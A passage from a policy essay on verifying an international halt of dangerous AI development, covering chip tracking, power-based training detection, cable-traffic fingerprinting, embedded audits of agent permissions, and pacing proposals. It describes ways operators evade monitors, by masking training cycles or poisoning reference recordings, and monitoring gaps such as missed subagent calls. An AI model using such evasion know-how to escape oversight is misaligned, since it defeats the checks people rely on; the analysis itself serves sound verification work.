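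### Finding chips and training runs

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready the tools for a halt were in July 2025. It gives its highest rating, for measures with no technological hurdles, to compute thresholds, inspections of data centres, and monitoring of whole data centres. Capability thresholds and inspections of a developer's safety and security practices get a medium rating, meaning they needed significant work before real use. Monitoring through software or special features on the chips gets the lowest.

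The list doesn't include access. The closest item is probably the inspection of security practices, so an access condition would start from a weaker position than a compute threshold.

Governments can find big data centres fairly easily, but small ones are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the facilities for only 15% of them. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and governments could do better, but hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

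Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which is far below the size satellites can find. They estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in a week, so a run of 10²⁴ would take about two years. A cluster of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could finish the same run in little more than a day. To find clusters between those sizes, inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and the tracking of new chips.

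Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can look for signs of training in its electricity use. Large training runs switch between heavy computation and communication between chips in a cycle that lasts about a second, and the power draw rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this cycle even when it drifts. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

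An operator could try to hide a run by greatly varying the amount of work in each cycle. The best version evaded detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, training hidden this way also needed 93% to 267% more computing to get the same result. These results are encouraging for a cheap meter, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. It also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself. RL may be harder to recognise because much of its computing goes on the model's own attempts at tasks, which look more like ordinary use.

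Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a closer measurement on real hardware. A verifier clamps a probe to a chip's power supply, records the current while the chip does the work its operator has declared, and later checks for departures from that recording. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained hidden training, and detected short bursts of training after a median of three seconds. The test used one chip and a small model.

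When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. An operator who secretly includes forbidden work in the reference recording can therefore keep the monitor from detecting hidden training. An access score based on a developer's own list of normal connections would have the same weakness.

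### Checking network rules, credentials and internal use

None of these measurements shows what a model can access. Two copies of a model could draw almost the same power even if only one had a browser.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, come closest to a way of checking. They propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to compute a hash of the passing data, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. The inspecting government would get the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported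 record.

If a cluster was supposed to be isolated, any traffic at all would be informative. A data centre that also serves customers would be harder to judge, because inspectors would have to work out which traffic came from the training run. The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It would work only if somebody guarded the site against hidden cables and transmitters.

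The proposed taps also miss everything that happens inside the building. A model with permission to rewrite the company's training code could do so without sending any data past them. An inspector has to look at the developer's own systems to learn about permissions, credentials and internal use.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent evaluators with employee-like access could examine what an agent's permissions allow, test whether it can get around them, and run its activity through the company's monitors to see what those miss. METR's pilot at Anthropic found that the monitoring there missed all calls to subagents, the helper agents that another agent starts. In the investigation of OpenAI's July incident, about 10% of agent activity was missing from the records. A declaration of access based on such records could be wrong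 even if it were made honestly.

Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about monitoring go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their systems, so they recommend continuous assessments. They suggest that evaluators could also check compliance with future commitments on pacing. The approximate times below show why one visit isn't enough.

| What a treaty might limit | How outsiders could check it | How quickly it can change |
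|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Sales records, satellites, inspections | Weeks or months |
| A large training run | Power meters, inspectors on site | Hours to start, but usually weeks to finish |
| A model's capability | Tests of checkpoints | Days or weeks of training |
| Network connections | Taps on cables, tests from inside the sandbox | Minutes |
| Credentials and permissions | Access to the developer's systems | Minutes |
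| Internal use of a model | Records of agents' work, interviews with staff | Hours |

A company may accept a domestic evaluator with this much access but is less likely to accept a foreign one, because someone who can see every permission and security gap in a laboratory can also steal from it. Nuclear inspections face a milder version of this problem, and countries can refuse individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes one possible solution in which an AI system would inspect the sensitive material, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both sides would first have to trust that system, and IFP doesn't consider the technology mature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI.

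An international body could probably check a compute limit soon, and a few broad access rules, such as a ban on outside connections, somewhat later. A detailed access score that decided whether a run must halt would be much harder to check. That favors standing conditions over the access-required draft, at least until governments have inspectors inside the laboratories. The sliding scale could work in the meantime if runs counted as connected by default, but it would then resemble a low capability limit with exceptions.

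### The pacing letter and the proposals around it

Halting on capability alone has been proposed before. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme for AI developers, was built around tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Most later treaty proposals use compute instead. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and all the thresholds they list are amounts of compute or numbers of chips.

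The employees' letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), calls for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" but sets no threshold. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* defends this vagueness on the grounds that people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree to prepare. That seems politically sound, and the vagueness probably helped the letter get more than 1,200 signatures. But supporters of all three drafts could sign it, so it can't settle whether access belongs in a halt.

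The companies have a reason to prefer an international rule to their own, because a company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains. Isolating a model during training carries the same risk, since it may leave a company with a worse product than its rivals', so a shared standing condition could make safer training easier to adopt.

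Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter as too mild, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. He doubts that security measures would work against AI that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, access limits are useful only for weaker models, and a halt has to begin before isolation stops working. This supports leaving access out of the trigger, or at least setting a capability ceiling like the one in the sliding scale.

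IFP proposes a more definite meaning for "pacing". Governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. The trigger would be an activity inside the company, so it is closer to a trigger based on internal use than to one based on compute. IFP also wants guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs, which would be a standing condition on autonomy. It warns that without better verification, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments can check that a data centre is switched off more easily than they can check what it is running.

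The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written for American regulation in the week after the letter, gives the most detailed set of options. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. A softer version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, with most of that research published. Both options limit how companies use computing power, but neither would reduce the access of existing models. They might even increase it, because companies would want customers to use the computing power set aside for them.

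Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Of the four options, this comes closest to an access rule because it restricts what a new model may work on. The wait is also much longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait. But the option doesn't stop training, and a new model could still have live internet access during RL.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk, which might require each company to keep its risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Independent assessors inside the companies would estimate the risk. Access would matter a great deal, because a company could lower its estimated risk by isolating a model or withdrawing it from internal use. The cap resembles the sliding scale but relies on the assessors' judgment instead of a formula. It would be easier to abuse than a fixed share of compute.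 The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use the cap to punish a company it disliked.

For an international version, the group would keep broadly the same options but require stronger checks. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes its recommended plan, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived. Under the plan, countries modify their chips so that the chips can run models but not train them. If governments had to act without that preparation, the group thinks each country might need to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. Every model on those chips would then lose its access, including models that were doing no harm.
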